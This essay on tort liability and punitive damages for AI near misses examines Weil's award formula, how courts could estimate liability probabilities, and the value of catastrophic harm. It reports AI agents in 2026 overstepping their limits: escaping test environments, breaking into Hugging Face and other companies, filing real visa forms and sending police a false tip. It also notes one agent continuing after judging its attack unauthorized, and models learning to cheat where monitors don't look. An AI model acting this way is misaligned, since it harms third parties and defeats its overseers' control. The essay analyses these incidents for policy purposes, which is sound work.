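The incidents of 2026 show that at least some worrying systems fail early and visibly. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running mainly on an unreleased research model escaped their test environment and searched online for the test answers. They broke into Hugging Face's systems by combining previously unknown software flaws with login credentials that the company's users had exposed.

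*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to July 9–13 and reports that OpenAI's models broke into four accounts on four online services. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the models ran code on 41 servers at Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories.

Courts can easily compensate this kind of harm. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes rebuilding the compromised machines, replacing credentials and bringing in outside forensic specialists. The company found no tampering with the public models it hosts. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* that the company rebuilt about a third of its systems.

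OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board, but the people on call decided the evaluation could continue. On July 5, the company's security staff began responding to an outage the agents had caused. The leaders of that response didn't realize the agents were communicating with one another, and the tests soon resumed.

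Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It told the police and, on July 16, the public, without knowing whose system had attacked it. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on July 20, eleven days after the attack began, partly by luck. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because they had been used in the attack. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

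The legal response came from state officials. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. Sabin's account of the aftermath mentions no lawsuit by Hugging Face, and the two companies had worked together on Hugging Face's technical report. This matters for the scheme because *q* includes only near misses for which a developer is held liable. If Hugging Face could win no more than its repair bill, it may not find it worthwhile to sue another company in its industry. A claim to even a small part of *N* would give it more reason to sue.

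### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic found its models had broken into real companies three times. Neither Anthropic nor the companies had noticed until that week. Anthropic notified the companies but declined to name them publicly.

Anthropic did not discover a fourth break-in, from January 2026, until August. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some in which the model had internet access. Staff found the missed transcripts while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. The intrusion therefore went unnoticed for about seven months,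 even though Anthropic kept records and had employees willing to search them.

In October Anthropic disclosed that its models had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data and exploited a basic software flaw. In one incident, Claude Haiku 4.5 falsely told the Philadelphia police that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description in a murder case, according to *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic also disclosed that agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, one in May and nineteen in August according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agents did this after practice versions of the site failed to load.

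Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes these cases as having had "minimal real-world impact." The company notified each agency and briefed the White House. The public learned of the cases on October 9, about five months after the first visa form. Without compensable harm, Weil's formula would produce no award.

### How closely each incident is connected to catastrophe

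An incident is useful to Weil's scheme only if preventing it would also reduce catastrophic risk. The breach of Hugging Face is the best candidate. OpenAI could have closed one way out of the test environment by fixing the software flaw its agents used, but training the model to stop when it can't do a task legitimately would make it safer wherever it runs.

There is good evidence that training was part of the problem. One agent reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized," mentioned the risk, and then returned to its goal. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded agents in training for exploiting their surroundings. The company at first treated the breach mainly as a security failure, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion to models that used misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.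 A company that corrected this tendency would probably reduce the chance of a much worse accident.

The agents, however, were trying to pass a test, not take over anything, and Forlini reports that they ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. Someone who fears a patient, deceptive AI system could reasonably say that these agents were neither patient nor very deceptive. The breach is evidence that systems will break rules to finish a task, but it is weaker evidence about systems with goals of their own.

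The link is weaker for the four break-ins by Anthropic's models. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake connected it to the internet. Correct settings would have prevented all four incidents without changing the model. The visa forms are somewhere in between. Blocking the real website would have prevented them, but an agent that carries on with the real form when the practice one fails is behaving a little like the agents that couldn't solve OpenAI's test.

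The link is weakest in the suits over suicides. Ramakrishnan lists *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI* among the first major tort suits about this kind of AI. A developer could respond by checking users' ages, recognizing signs of distress and directing people to a crisis line. These measures might save lives, but they would do little to stop a system from escaping its developer's control. There may be some connection, since a model that encourages a suicidal user is also doing something its developer presumably didn't want, but it is much looser than at Hugging Face.

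Weil would use elasticity to account for such differences when dividing up the award. Suppose one system causes a death, with compensable harm of $10 million, and a break-in that does $5 million of damage. Suppose also that preventing the death has an elasticity of 0.05 with respect to catastrophic risk, and preventing the break-in an elasticity of 0.5. The average, weighted by harm, is 0.2. If the punitive damages come to $2 billion in total, the shares are:

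| Injury | Share of harm | Relative elasticity | Share of award | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 2/3 | 0.05/0.2 | 1/6 | $333 million |
| Break-in | 1/3 | 0.5/0.2 | 5/6 | $1.67 billion |

The hacked company would receive five times as much as the family, although it suffered half the harm. Many people would find that repugnant, but the scheme requires it because the payment is meant to change what the developer does about catastrophic risk, and a court can learn little about that risk from the family's loss. The scheme also has a practical problem, because the companies that Claude hacked did not know they had a case, whereas a grieving family usually knows which chatbot was involved.

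### Removing the incidents and leaving the danger

Developers can avoid near misses without making their systems safer. After the October disclosures, Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal tests. This is a sensible precaution and would have prevented the visa forms and the police tip. But the model will have the same tendencies after release, when customers connect it to their email and bank accounts. Isolation can also fail, as it did at OpenAI, where many of the agents were never supposed to have internet access.

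A developer could also penalize a model in training whenever a monitor catches it cheating. The model may learn not to cheat, or to cheat where the monitor doesn't look. People would see fewer incidents either way, but in the second case the developer has made the system more dangerous while apparently improving its safety record.

Developers can also pay victims to keep quiet. This can weaken deterrence if the victim doesn't know what its case is worth. A victim that knows it could win $1.67 billion in court won't settle for the cost of repairs, but one that knows only that someone entered its network may accept $6 million for $5 million of damage. Unless the developer tells it, the victim has little way of knowing that the intruder was an AI system that had ignored its instructions.

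In principle, courts can remove most of the benefit of suppressing incidents by raising the award in the remaining cases as near misses become rarer. But they would need to find out quickly that the developer had suppressed incidents. That could be hard, because a company can change its network settings in an afternoon and a court may not see another case for years.

Elasticity weighting is a partial answer. If most of the award is for break-ins by disobedient agents, a developer has more reason to work on disobedience than on minor errors unrelated to catastrophe. But weighting by type of injury doesn't distinguish the developer that retrained its model from the one that only disconnected it. To distinguish them, the jury has to examine the system itself and assign a lower *N* to the retrained one.

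### Reasons not to look

Ramakrishnan objects that the threat of tort liability is likely to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. This especially worries him because society relies heavily on them to discover those risks. A memo warning managers of a danger can help a plaintiff show recklessness, which can make an ordinary compensation claim much more expensive.

The records from 2026 illustrate the problem. OpenAI's technical report contains a dated list of warnings that any future plaintiff could use, including the June alert after which staff let the test continue. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, wrote to Anthropic to ask whether anyone saw unusual network traffic before July 23, whether anyone collected network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them. Any competent plaintiff's lawyer would ask the same questions, and a company that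 had kept no logs would have less to hand over.

Weil's "should have known" standard is meant to stop a company from lowering its damages by refusing to test. How well it works depends on what juries assume about an untested system. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new system carries $20 billion of expected catastrophic harm, and otherwise it carries none. A $10 million test would show whether the system is dangerous, and fixing a dangerous system would cost $5 billion, mostly through delay. Assume the developer expects to pay whatever juries estimate *N* to be.

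| Developer's choice | Expected cost if juries judge untested systems correctly | Expected cost if juries put an untested system's *N* at $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't test | $2 billion | $200 million |
| Tests, and fixes any danger | $510 million | $510 million |
| Tests, and releases the system regardless | $2.01 billion | $2.01 billion |

Testing a system and fixing its problems is by far the cheapest choice for the developer, and the best for society, when juries judge untested systems correctly. But the developer is better off not testing if juries take a lack of alarming records to mean that there was little to be alarmed about.

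Juries don't have to be very accurate for testing to save the developer money. In this example, they only need to put the untested system's *N* above $510 million, about a quarter of the true figure. A court could make that more likely by telling jurors to assume the worst reasonable estimate when a developer skipped a standard test. This instruction would be harder to apply to a danger nobody outside the company had thought of, since no expert could testify that a reasonable developer would have tested for it.

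The incentive to avoid evidence should therefore be weaker under Weil's reforms than under existing law, where a developer with no warning on file may owe no punitive damages. Victims also wouldn't need internal records to prove carelessness, because strict liability doesn't require that proof. Ramakrishnan would reduce the need for such records while keeping negligence law. If a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, he would let the plaintiff reach a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. Hacking a company would seem to qualify. But under either proposal, the developer's own files would still be the best evidence of *N*, and billions of dollars could be at stake.

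Developers looked for evidence in 2026 and published much of what they found. Anthropic had a model review 9.2 million transcripts, though the review could only have turned up bad news. This is evidence against the most cynical view of these companies, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was facing a multibillion-dollar award for a near miss. When OpenAI's staff contacted Hugging Face about the credentials, they risked at most a great deal of embarrassment and some litigation. If the message could have led to a $20 billion judgment, the company's lawyers would have wanted to review it before staff sent it.

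### Duties to report

A legal duty to report incidents would give AI companies more reason to disclose them. After Anthropic's October disclosures, the White House's AI task force said that AI companies must notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models. By Cross's account, it also told them to cooperate with law enforcement and called the requirement "not optional." The 2026 break-ins showed that a victim may not know it has been hacked, or by whom, and notifying victims addresses that problem.

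The reporting rules written so far leave large gaps. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress on July 23, would require reports of a short list of events, including ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage, and a model hiding its actions from monitors. But it would exempt anything that happens during structured testing, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Both the Hugging Face breach and Claude's break-ins happened during structured testing. The bill's draft is dated July 13, before anyone had announced the breach. European reporting rules may also not cover the internal model that carried out most of the breach, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

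Lawmakers could close these gaps by requiring a report whenever a model reaches somebody else's systems without permission, even during a test. They would still have to decide who may read the reports. If plaintiffs can use them, more near misses will lead to lawsuits, and companies will write the reports as defensively as they can. Confidential reports would probably be franker, but they'd do less to help victims sue. A compromise would be to tell the victim the basic facts and give the developer's analysis of the danger only to the government.

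A company with a duty to report incidents also can't report one it hasn't noticed. OpenAI could not have told Hugging Face about the attack on July 13, because it didn't know.

### Whether large awards change what companies do

All of this assumes that companies would respond to the prospect of punitive damages. The main evidence against that assumption is still Viscusi's 1998 comparison of states with and without punitive damages. According to *Publicity and the Optimal Punitive Damage Multiplier* (Yun 2001), Viscusi thought the best punitive award in corporate safety and environmental cases was zero, because such awards did not deter companies and the right amount was hard to choose.

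Comparing states is a fairer test for facilities like chemical plants, which stay in one state, than for AI, because an AI developer usually trains one model for everyone. Awards in a few large states could change that model everywhere, and Viscusi's comparison would not show the effect.

This doesn't show that punitive damages do deter, so the case for near-miss awards has to rest mostly on theory.

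Viscusi also warned that awards could snowball if juries ignore the effect of one verdict on later cases. Suppose the first $20 billion judgment against an AI developer leads other victims to check whether they have a claim, raising *q* from 10 to 30 percent. With *N* at $2 billion, the correct award falls to about $6.7 billion. If juries keep awarding $20 billion because the first one did, developers will expect to pay $6 billion for $2 billion of risk, and they may abandon systems that are worth building.

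The companies' behavior in 2026 offers limited evidence of how they would respond. After the breach, OpenAI delayed training runs and the release of its next model, Astra, and tightened its test environments, though no court had ordered punitive damages. Bad publicity, political pressure and the company's own alarm were apparently enough to get a quick response once the harm was public. Weil wants developers to be that careful before an incident. In this case, that would have meant changing the decision of a few people on call on June 27, who had an alert and a test they wanted to finish. Whether a possible award years later would have made them stop the test depends on whether their managers had already turned that risk into a rule about when to stop.

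## Whether courts could estimate the probability of liability

A company can use a possible award to set a rule for when to stop a test only if it has some idea how large the award would be. In Polinsky and Shavell's formula, the size depends on the liability probability, *p*, which courts would have to estimate. Weil's scheme depends on the near-miss liability probability, *q*, which is even harder to estimate. Courts have little practice estimating either, and in experiments most jurors ignored or misused the probability even when researchers gave it to them.

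### The parts of the probability

Before a defendant pays, somebody has to notice the harm, trace it to the defendant, sue, and win or get a settlement. Suppose half the people a product injures notice the injury, 40 percent of those work out what caused it, half of those sue, and half of those who sue win or get a settlement. The probability of liability, *p*, is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5 percent, and total damages for a $100,000 injury should be $100,000 / 0.05, or $2 million.

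A court that overestimated each of these shares by a fifth would put the probability of liability at 10.4 percent and award about $965,000, less than half of what it should. Each estimate would still seem reasonable, since 60 percent isn't far from 50. If the court put two shares a fifth too high and two a fifth too low, the errors would nearly cancel, giving 4.6 percent. But there is reason to expect mostly overestimates, because judges and lawyers spend their careers with victims who noticed the harm, traced it and sued, and rarely meet the others.

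An error of one percentage point changes the award most when the probability of liability is small. A court that estimates 51 percent instead of 50 lowers the award by about 2 percent, while one that estimates 2 percent instead of 1 cuts it in half.

Random mistakes don't cancel out either. Suppose *p* is 2 percent, so the right award for a $100,000 harm is $5 million, and half of all courts estimate 1 percent while the other half estimate 3. Their estimates are right on average, but they award $10 million and $3.3 million, which average $6.7 million, a third too much. Weil's tolerance for random errors therefore doesn't extend to errors in estimating a small probability, which can make the average award too high even when juries' estimates are right on average.

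The probability can also change once a verdict makes the news. Yun calculates awards for a case with 100 victims, each of whom has a 10 percent chance of discovering the harm and is certain to win if they do. The ordinary formula sets total damages at ten times the harm. But if each successful suit has an even chance of attracting publicity that raises the chance of discovery to 90 percent, the right figure is only about 1.35 times the harm. To calculate it, the jury in the first case would have to predict how much publicity its verdict will get.

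### A defendant who did not escape

In *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently*, Feigenson (2003) quotes and criticizes model jury instructions by Polinsky and Shavell. Under these instructions, jurors would first estimate how likely the defendant was to escape liability. Their estimate would be relatively low if the harm was easy to notice and likely to lead to a lawsuit, and relatively high if victims might not have connected the harm with the defendant or if the defendant tried to hide it. They would then look up the matching multiplier in a table based on the formula. Jurors would also choose an amount for punishment, and the final award would fall between that amount and the one based on the multiplier.

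These are sensible things for a juror to think about. But they don't help much in deciding whether "relatively high" means 90 percent or 99 percent, and total damages are ten times as large at 99 percent.

Jurors would also be making this estimate about a company that had already been caught, so they may find it hard to believe that it nearly got away. *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 1999) suggests that hindsight might lead jurors to set awards too low for this reason.

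Hindsight affects how people judge accidents. In one experiment that Feigenson reviews, a railroad wanted to carry toxic herbicides along mountain track that federal safety officials had declared hazardous. One third of the participants who didn't know what would happen would have kept the railroad off the track, while two thirds of those who knew that an accident had followed voted for punitive damages. Feigenson points out that the two groups also received somewhat different information, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of hindsight, but he considers the effect well established by other research. Participants didn't have to estimate the railroad's chance of being caught, though it would be odd if hindsight didn't affect that estimate too.

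The cases that reach court are also a misleading sample. For example, a company might cause 100 equally harmful accidents, of which 50 are conspicuous, with a 50 percent chance of liability, and 50 are obscure, with a 2 percent chance. About 25 of the conspicuous accidents and one of the obscure ones will reach court. If each jury uses the right probability, the company pays double the harm in the conspicuous cases and 50 times the harm in the obscure one, so it pays for all 100 accidents. But if juries use the average probability among the cases in court, they will put *p* at about 48 percent, and the company will pay for only about 54 accidents.

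### What jurors did with the number

Schkade and colleagues tested whether people take the chance of liability into account when they are told what it is. They gave 699 people eligible for jury service in Phoenix, Arizona, three personal injury cases each. In one, a five-year-old swallowed allergy pills from a bottle with a misleading "childproof" label. In every case, the jury had already awarded $200,000 in compensation and the defendant made about $150 million a year. The researchers explained why victims often go unpaid and said that companies end up paying in 1 out of 100, 1 out of 10 or 1 out of 5 such situations, and the participants then set punitive damages.

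| Chance of liability | Typical punitive award | Punitive damages under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $894,000 | $19.8 million |
| 1 in 10 | $973,000 | $1.8 million |
| 1 in 5 | $1,012,000 | $800,000 |

The typical awards are geometric means, which keep a few enormous awards from dominating the result. These typical awards hardly differ, and the small differences were not statistically significant and were in the opposite direction from the one the formula requires. At 1 in 5, the typical award happened to be fairly close to the formula's amount, but at 1 in 100 it was less than a twentieth of that amount.

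The participants had heard that punitive damages are meant to deter as well as punish, but nobody had told them that a lower chance of liability calls for a larger award. The experiment therefore shows only that people don't come up with the formula on their own. Schkade and colleagues accept that jurors might behave differently if someone explained the formula to them.

They also questioned 84 students at the University of Chicago Law School, which teaches the economics of deterrence in the first year. In one question, a judge canceled $300,000 in punitive damages against a reckless employer because the injured worker was certain to receive full compensation. In the other, the tax authorities raised penalties in Utah because they had fewer agents there than in California. About 84 percent of the students disagreed with the judge, and 75 percent with the tax policy.

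Feigenson objects that the employer was "grotesquely reckless" and that the students could only keep the punitive damages or cancel them. The students may have wanted deterrence and punishment too. His criticism of the question about the worker is fair, but it doesn't explain why most of them also rejected the tax policy, where nobody's behavior was especially shocking.

Viscusi gave his 353 participants the formula, using Polinsky and Shavell's instructions and table. By Feigenson's account, 7 percent gave no figure for deterrence and 78 percent gave a wrong one, leaving about 15 percent who got it right. When the chance of liability was 1 percent, the correct punitive award was 99 times compensation, but participants' figures came to less than twice compensation. Viscusi also found that people abandoned the formula when they heard what the plaintiff's lawyer wanted or read about a similar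 award in the news.

Feigenson thinks the instructions were too complicated and that many participants probably gave up before they reached the multiplication. Simpler instructions might have worked better. A court could also ask the jury only for a probability and leave the arithmetic to the judge. That would remove the multiplication errors, but a real jury would still have to estimate the probability, which would be the hardest part and which the researchers had supplied to participants.

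Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, criticizes this line of research more broadly. He points out that Exxon paid for much of it and cited it in litigation. He also argues that the simulated trials were very short, left out information such as the defendant's proposals on damages, and gave participants information that overwhelmingly favored the plaintiff. These are good reasons to distrust the claim that juries punish companies too harshly, but they don't explain Viscusi's result at 1 percent. A bias toward plaintiffs should have pushed the figures up, yet they were about a fiftieth of what the table required. For harms that rarely lead to liability, these experiments suggest that awards would be far too small, whereas people who worry about punitive damages usually fear that juries will award too much.

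Judges might do better than jurors. Viscusi (2000), in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, found that a sample of state judges made fewer mistakes about risk than almost 500 people eligible for jury service. In one set of scenarios that Feigenson describes, an airline declined to make a $2,000 repair that would have prevented $1,500 of expected losses. The airline's decision was correct by economic standards, but 84 percent of the mock jurors would have awarded punitive damages, compared with about 30 percent of the judges. Feigenson replies that jurors may reasonably expect a company to spend somewhat more on safety than the expected loss. However, these scenarios tested attitudes to risk more than skill at estimating the odds of a lawsuit.

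Neither judges nor jurors get much practice at assessing punitive damages. According to *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases*, juries in American state courts awarded punitive damages in less than 2 percent of their tort verdicts in 2005, and the median award was $55,000.

### Bedbugs in Chicago

The best-known judicial use of the idea is *Mathias v. Accor*, which Judge Posner decided for the federal appeals court in Chicago in 2003. A brother and sister had stayed at a Motel 6 infested with bedbugs. The motel had refused its exterminator's offer to spray every room for $500, and its staff told guests that the insects were ticks. The jury awarded each plaintiff $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages, and Posner upheld the award.

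In Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging, Judge Posner reasoned that a wrongdoer caught only half the time should pay twice as much when he is caught. The motel's staff told guests that its bedbugs were ticks, which may have put off lawsuits, and few people would go to the trouble of suing over $5,000. Under Polinsky and Shavell's model jury instructions, jurors would use the same cues to estimate the chance that a defendant would escape liability.

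But Posner never estimated *p*. If guests had a 50 percent chance of making the motel pay, each plaintiff should have received $10,000 in total. The $191,000 each received would be right if the chance was about 2.6 percent. The chance could have been that low, since most people with bug bites don't sue, but nobody in the case tried to find out. Posner noticed that the motel had 191 rooms and thought the jury had probably set the total at $1,000 a room. So the chance of escape helped justify a large award, but it had nothing to do with how the jury set the amount.

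Utah's Supreme Court had used a specific probability in *State Farm v. Campbell*, a case about an insurer that refused to settle a claim against its own customer. The court noted that State Farm would be punished in only 1 in 50,000 cases, and restored $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. The formula would have produced a total of $50 billion. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the award down six months before *Mathias* and said that this kind of argument had little to do with the harm the plaintiffs had suffered.

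Courts have accepted part of the economists' reasoning but have rarely done the calculation it calls for. Craswell lists opinions that used the reasoning before *Mathias*, by Posner, his colleague Frank Easterbrook and Justice Stephen Breyer. Later courts have mostly cited *Mathias* for a different point, that a very small compensatory award can support punitive damages many times as large. A judge can apply that rule without knowing *p*. In the Exxon case in 2008, the Supreme Court acknowledged that larger awards may be justified when wrongdoing is hard to detect, but it didn't tell lower courts to calculate the probability of detection.

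### Counting AI incidents

Unlike the motel, an AI developer has a written record of nearly everything its system did. An auditor can search a random sample of that record for harm that no victim reported.

Suppose a developer has 100 million transcripts, and an auditor checks 1 million of them and finds 20 cases of compensable harm. The best estimate is that there were 2,000 such cases in all. If the developer has paid 40 victims, the probability of liability, *p*, is about 2 percent. With only 20 cases in the sample, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.3 percent, so the right multiplier could be anywhere from about 30 to 77. Checking ten times as many transcripts would narrow the range for *p* to roughly 1.7 to 2.3 percent, which is closer than any jury could get by considering whether the harm was "noticeable."

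Logs reveal some harms better than others. A transcript will show an agent breaking into somebody's server, but it usually won't show that a user followed bad medical advice and became ill a month later. Recent victims may also sue later, so the number paid so far may be lower than the number eventually paid.

A public database of incidents would also help researchers estimate how many incidents there were in total. Researchers estimate the number of animals in a forest by marking some, releasing them, and seeing what share of the next catch is marked. They can do the same with two lists of incidents. Suppose victims have reported 40 incidents to the database, a search of the logs finds 50, and 10 are on both lists. Victims then reported a fifth of the incidents that the search found. If they also reported a fifth of the rest, there were about 200 in total. This method assumes that appearing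 on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. In practice, conspicuous incidents will tend to be on both, so the true total is probably higher and *p* lower.

An expert would have to explain all this to a jury. Jurors seem willing to make the effort to understand. In an Arizona study of trials where jurors could submit questions, jurors had questions for almost half of the expert witnesses, and only about 6 percent of those questions concerned the expert's credentials or experience. But *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases* also reports that both judges and juries find probabilities an especially difficult kind of evidence.

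A duty to notify victims would raise *p*. In the example of the product whose victims had a 5 percent chance of being paid, suppose the manufacturer had to tell them what had happened, and 95 percent of them then noticed the harm and 95 percent of those knew its source. If half of those still sued and half of the suits succeeded, *p* would rise to about 23 percent, and the multiplier would fall from 20 to a little over 4. The court could also estimate *p* more easily, because there would be less doubt about the chance that victims notice the harm and trace it. Companies don't always notice incidents themselves, as the months-long delays in 2026 showed, so such a duty would not raise *p* this much for every kind of harm.

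Publishing a model's weights eliminates most of these records, because anyone can then run or retrain the model without the developer seeing a transcript. A person whose savings disappear in an AI-assisted fraud may have no way to tell which model the thief used, let alone who altered it. The chance that a victim can trace the harm to the original developer might be 10 percent or 1 percent, and there would be no logs to check. The correct award would be ten times as large at 1 percent as at 10 percent. A court could reasonably assume a low figure because the developer chose to release the weights, but that would be more a policy choice than an estimate.

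### Why *q* is harder than *p*

A court can estimate *p* from even an imperfect audit, because *p* is a share of harms that have already happened. To estimate *q*, the court must also know how often conduct like the developer's leads to a near miss, and there have been hardly any near misses to count.

Suppose a court treats 30 deployments as comparable, and the one on trial is the first to lead to a near miss and liability. The simplest estimate of the probability of liability, *q*, is 1 in 30, or 3.3 percent. If the expected catastrophic harm, *N*, is $2 billion, the award should be *N*/*q*, or $60 billion. But the 95 percent confidence interval for *q* runs from less than 0.1 percent to about 17 percent, so the right award could be anywhere from about $12 billion to more than $2 trillion.

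The trial also distorts the count, since the court is asking about *q* only because this deployment went wrong. If the court leaves this deployment out, it has 29 deployments and no near misses, so its estimate of *q* is zero and the formula has no defined result. If it counts the deployment, it treats the event that started the lawsuit as a random draw. An actuary could combine the single event with expert opinion to get a more reasonable figure, but most of that figure would come from the opinion.

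People would also disagree about which incidents count as near misses. The records from 2026 contain one if only the breach of Hugging Face counts, and five if the four break-ins by Anthropic's models do too. The deployments may not be comparable either, because new models differ from old ones in ways that matter to the estimate.

Developers could run a system through thousands of simulated tasks and count how often it breaks rules, which would supply far more data than waiting for accidents. The court would still have to judge whether the system behaves the same way outside the simulation, and how often its rule-breaking would injure someone there. Logs and notification rules would help a court estimate the chance that a near miss leads to liability, but they would do much less to show how often a dangerous system causes near misses.

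### A table of multipliers

A legislature could take the estimate away from juries by writing the multipliers into law. The book that collects the experiments on jurors recommends considering something similar. As Vidmar quotes it, the proposal is to move toward civil fines, perhaps with a schedule of damages like those for workers' compensation. For harm done by AI systems, a table might look like this, with figures made up for illustration:

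| What the developer did | Assumed *p* | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Told the victim promptly | 50% | 2 |
| Did not notice, but kept full logs | 20% | 5 |
| Kept no usable logs | 5% | 20 |
| Knew and kept quiet | 2% | 50 |

A table like this would change the decision of a developer that discovers $1 million of harm before the victim does. Under ordinary damages, the developer's expected bill is $500,000 if it tells the victim and only $20,000 if it keeps quiet. With the multipliers, the expected bill is $1 million either way, so the developer no longer loses money by being honest but doesn't save any either. To reward honesty, the legislature would have to set the multiplier for concealment above 50 or the one for disclosure below 2.

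The table would often be wrong. If the chance of liability for developers with full logs ranges from 10 to 40 percent, a multiplier of 5 would make some of them pay as little as half of what they should and others as much as twice what they should. Better conduct often lowers the chance of liability too, so Craswell's argument about uniform multipliers suggests setting the figures somewhat below 1/*p*. Still, these errors are much smaller than those Viscusi's participants made at 1 percent. Developers and insurers would also know the table in advance and could plan around it, and legislators could revise it as audits produced better figures.

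For ordinary AI harms, a table would very probably do better than a jury, but voters may not like it. Most of the Chicago students objected when a tax agency adjusted penalties to the chance of detection, even though they had studied the reasons for doing so. Schkade and colleagues wonder whether people would mind less if a rule applied to everyone instead of singling out one state, but they did not test this.

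A table for *q* would be much less reliable, because a legislature has no more near misses to study than a court does. The legislature could at least set *q* before any particular accident, so hindsight about that accident would not affect the figure. But if it set *q* at 10 percent when the true figure was 1 percent, every developer would expect to pay only a tenth of *N*. Trout's fee would avoid this problem because it doesn't depend on *q*.

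Courts could also base the penalty on the precaution the defendant should have taken. *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis* (Cooter, 1999) argues that courts should usually impose the smallest penalty that will make people take the care the law requires. In its example, if drivers must spend $100 on a precaution that reduces the chance of a child's death by 1 in 10,000, damages of $1 million are enough to make the precaution worth taking. Similarly, if the law required a $10 million safety test, and skipping it raised a developer's chance of being held liable for a near miss by one percentage point, an award of $1 billion would be enough.

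A court using this method would need to know how much the test changes *q*, but it would not need *N*. Under negligence, an underestimate of that change could also be good enough. If the court assumed that skipping the test raised the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would set the award at $10 billion, and a developer that could pay that much would still run the test. Like any negligence rule, though, this method covers only precautions somebody has already thought of.

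## Whether courts could estimate the expected catastrophic harm

For dangers that nobody yet knows how to prevent, Weil's scheme requires a court to estimate the expected catastrophic harm, *N*. If the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm, the result depends on its probability:

| Chance of catastrophe | *N* | Award if *q* is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | $100 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $1 billion |
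| 1 in 500 | $2 billion | $20 billion |

All three probabilities are small, and few people could say which one best describes a new AI system, but the largest award is 200 times the smallest.

The $1 trillion is also a guess. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* collects estimates of what a catastrophic cyberattack would cost, and those for the United States range from $23.8 billion to $1.1 trillion. Much of the difference arises because the low figure includes only insured losses, while the high one includes five years of losses to the whole economy. A court could deal with that by deciding which losses to include, but it has no similar way to settle the probability.

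### What eight billion lives are worth

Weil's one-in-a-million risk of human extinction gives an *N* of $80 billion if each of eight billion lives is worth $10 million. The U.S. Department of Transportation now uses a higher figure, $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, which would raise *N* to about $114 billion. That figure comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to reduce their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. It's less clear what this implies about a risk to everyone at once. Somebody might pay $142 to avoid a small risk to himself and much more to avoid the same risk to himself, his children and everyone else.

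The method goes back to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013), which set the value at $9.1 million and told analysts to repeat their calculations with $5.2 million and $12.9 million. Those two values would put *N* at about $42 billion and $103 billion, a small range compared with the disagreement over probability.

Governments can also stop using such figures, as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did in January 2026 when it stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The agency said its earlier methods had often given the public "false precision and confidence," according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026) adds that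 the EPA will still estimate how much pollution its rules prevent while it considers other techniques, and that critics accused it of valuing human life at zero. A developer's lawyer could quote the EPA against any estimate of *N*, since scientists know far more about air pollution than about AI catastrophes. But if a jury left extinction out of the award because the harm was hard to estimate, it would in effect be valuing that harm at zero.

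Tort law's lower figures for a death mostly cover the support and companionship that survivors have lost. Extinction would leave no survivors, so a court that applied the usual rules literally might count very little harm. Weil said on AXRP that changing how tort law values deaths matters more here than elsewhere.

The $80 billion also leaves out everyone not yet born. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a mistake. Some hold that nobody is worse off for never having existed, while others count the loss of future lives as the worst part of extinction. About 130 million people are born each year. If that continued for 10,000 years, extinction would prevent 1.3 trillion lives, and a one-in-a-million chance of it would add $13 trillion to *N*. But economists usually give future benefits less weight than present ones. At a discount rate of 2 percent a year, future births would add only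 $65 billion, even if they continued at the current rate forever.

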